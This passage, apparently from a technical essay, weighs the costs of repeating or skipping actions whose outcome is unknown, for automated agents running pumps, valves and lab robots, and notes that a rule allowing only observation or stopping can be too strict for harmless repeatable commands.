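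The figures are different for a welcome message. If a duplicate costs the company ten cents in annoyance and a missing message costs $5 in lost business, the software should send the message again even if the first one probably arrived. This is one reason practices that suit office software work badly for pumps.

Some physical actions are also safe to repeat. "Open the cooling valve to 60%" has no further effect if the valve is already at 60%, but failing to open it could let a reactor overheat. ADF-EA's rule for unknown outcomes allows only observation or stopping, so it would block a second command. That is too strict when repeating an action is harmless and missing it could be dangerous. As with automatic restarts, fixed logic should handle such actions, along with commands to stop a pump or close a drain.

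If a laboratory robot may or may not have added a reagent to a spare sample, it can discard the sample and start again. If the sample is the only one, a second dose could destroy it, so a delay of several hours is usually the smaller loss. The delay matters more when an agent works alone at night, as in QuEra's pilot.

For most equipment, checking first is much less expensive than either mistake. A level reading takes seconds, and even a ten-minute walk to the tank costs far less than a ruined batch. Spending on better evidence can therefore reduce both kinds of loss. If the link dropped during a transfer once a week and each stop cost the plant $500, the delays would cost $26,000 a year. A second level gauge that settled most of these cases within a minute would probably pay for itself in the first year.
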